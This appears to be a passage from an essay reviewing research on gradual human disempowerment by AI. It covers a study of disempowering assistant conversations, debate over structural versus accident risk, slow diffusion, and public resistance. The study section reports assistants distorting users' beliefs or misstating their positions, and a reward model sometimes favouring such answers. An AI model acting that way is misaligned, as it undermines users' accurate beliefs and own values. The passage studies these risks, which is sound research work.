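In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and two of their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper calls people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. In one of its examples, a person who wants to save a forest asks AI to write a public comment, and the comment misstates their position.

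An automated tool rated each conversation for its potential to have these effects. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, given to fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of user who sends ratings may also have changed.

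Users gave these conversations more approval than average. Developers use people's preferences to train later models, so this approval could influence how those models behave. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model used to score responses in training. It sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher, although its makers had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. If training rewards disempowering answers, they could spread without any user or developer wanting them to.

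The study does not measure the kind of disempowerment that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Under its definition, even a prisoner can be empowered if they understand their situation and act on their own values. So can a worker who knows exactly why she lost her job and votes accordingly in an election that no longer affects policy. The study could therefore find a disempowerment rate of zero in a population that was completely disempowered in Kulveit and colleagues' sense. Sharma and colleagues suggest that competition could link the two kinds of disempowerment, because teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work departs from human values. They argue for this but do not test it.

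*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale of effective human agency from 0, where people have no meaningful influence, to 1, where they have strong influence. It counts a low score as permanent disempowerment only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. The scale is shorthand and has no procedure for scoring a real country. It also doesn't specify how influence is shared, so a society in which a hundred people decide everything might score as high as a democracy.

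Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model of wages, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's simulations. As AI takes over tasks, wages rise at first, then collapse before AI has taken over all of them. Rising wages would therefore be weak evidence against their scenario. The model assumes that the share of tasks only people can do falls to zero within a fixed time, which is one of the main points in dispute.

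### Whether "structural" names a kind of risk

David Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argued that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. Krueger, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected to calling a disaster an accident when developers should have seen it coming. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied in the comments that the word "accident" does assign blame, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" sounds much more as if nobody in particular did anything wrong.

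Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful. So the two differed mainly over how people would understand the words. Krueger's claim about the large majority depends on a different question, whether structural risk is a separate category.

Such proportions are hard to interpret because they can add up to more than 100%. Suppose a careless developer in a race has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. The chance would be 2% if the developer were careful, or 1% if it were still careless but not in a race. More care would remove 80% of the risk, and ending the race would remove 90%. These add up to 170% because each remedy removes some of the risk that the other would have removed. One could therefore truthfully describe most of the risk as either accident risk or structural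 risk.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* avoids the problem by considering how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk. The same approach applies to Critch's imagined "flash war", in which two countries set their weapons to retaliate automatically and a faulty sensor starts a war that kills everyone. Better sensors would have reduced the risk, and so would a relationship that did not depend on threats.

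The *Clarifications* post also lists harms that could fit the narrow category, since they involve neither malice nor incompetence. One example is monopolies that form because AI makes large companies easier to run. Its author later decided that sorting risks by whether they are "mostly" due to malice, incompetence or incentives was confusing, since the three usually mix.

A commenter on the post preferred the law's distinctions between intent, known side effects, recklessness, negligence and accident. These work well for judging one actor at a time. But if a court judges negligence by what a profession normally does, once every accountant has stopped doing the check, none of them is negligent. Explaining how the normal practice changed would still require a structural account.

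### Slow diffusion and time to adapt

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, an argument they restate in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, and that a long chain of causes separates development from deployment. Individuals, companies and governments can intervene at many points along that chain, so they think the speed of development matters less than people assume. They believe this would hold even if AI systems learned to improve themselves.

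Narayanan's presentation describes limits on speed at every stage from invention to widespread use. Self-driving cars took decades because developers had to train them on real roads, and factories had to reorganise before electricity was much use. The gap on GitHub between code written and software released also suggests that human work slows the effects.

The same evidence supports the opposite conclusion about oversight. In the earlier formula for code and human work, extra code soon stops raising output if human work stays fixed. If software could increase both coding and reviewing tenfold, output would also rise tenfold. The cheaper everything else becomes, the more a company gains by replacing the people who slow it down, if software can do their jobs. So a bottleneck can delay the effects of AI for years while increasing the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

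Their scenario could also unfold slowly. They write that it could happen without any single great advance, through many small changes that each seem reasonable. Slow diffusion gives institutions more time to respond, but they may still not act soon enough. Suppose Parliament can raise the limit on accountants' compensation only while fewer than half of all firms have dropped the check, because after that the firms would block it. Parliament has ten years if 5% of all firms drop the check each year, but only five if 10% do. Five years is too few if it takes three years to notice the errors and three more to pass a law.

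### Resistance

The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out the people who would resist it. He examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms from AI slowly weaken society until it collapses. He says both include only feedback that makes things worse and treat the public as onlookers.

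He gives several reasons to expect opposition. People act on what they believe is coming, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. Fear of AI could therefore disrupt politics before AI does, a possibility he calls a "social singularity". Technology has provoked organised resistance before, from the Luddites who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better able to organise. Countries with different laws and welfare systems will probably take different paths, so he doubts that any loss of control would be global.

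These are good reasons to doubt that the process would be smooth, but weaker reasons to doubt where it would end. Jedlička himself notes that the direct effects of the Luddites' revolt were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also ask why people would not notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and that a country that gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect its citizens' influence might end up weaker than countries that did not. The second answer again assumes that competition between states is strong and quick, but selection among states has been slow except when they copy one another.

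Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to help governments predict and suppress unrest. In Granovetter's crowd, detaining only the person with a threshold of 1 might be enough to stop a riot from spreading, because the first rioter would then act alone. In a large crowd, however, somebody would probably join by mistake and take that person's place. A government would then have to find and detain many potential protesters, who may not know in advance that they would protest.
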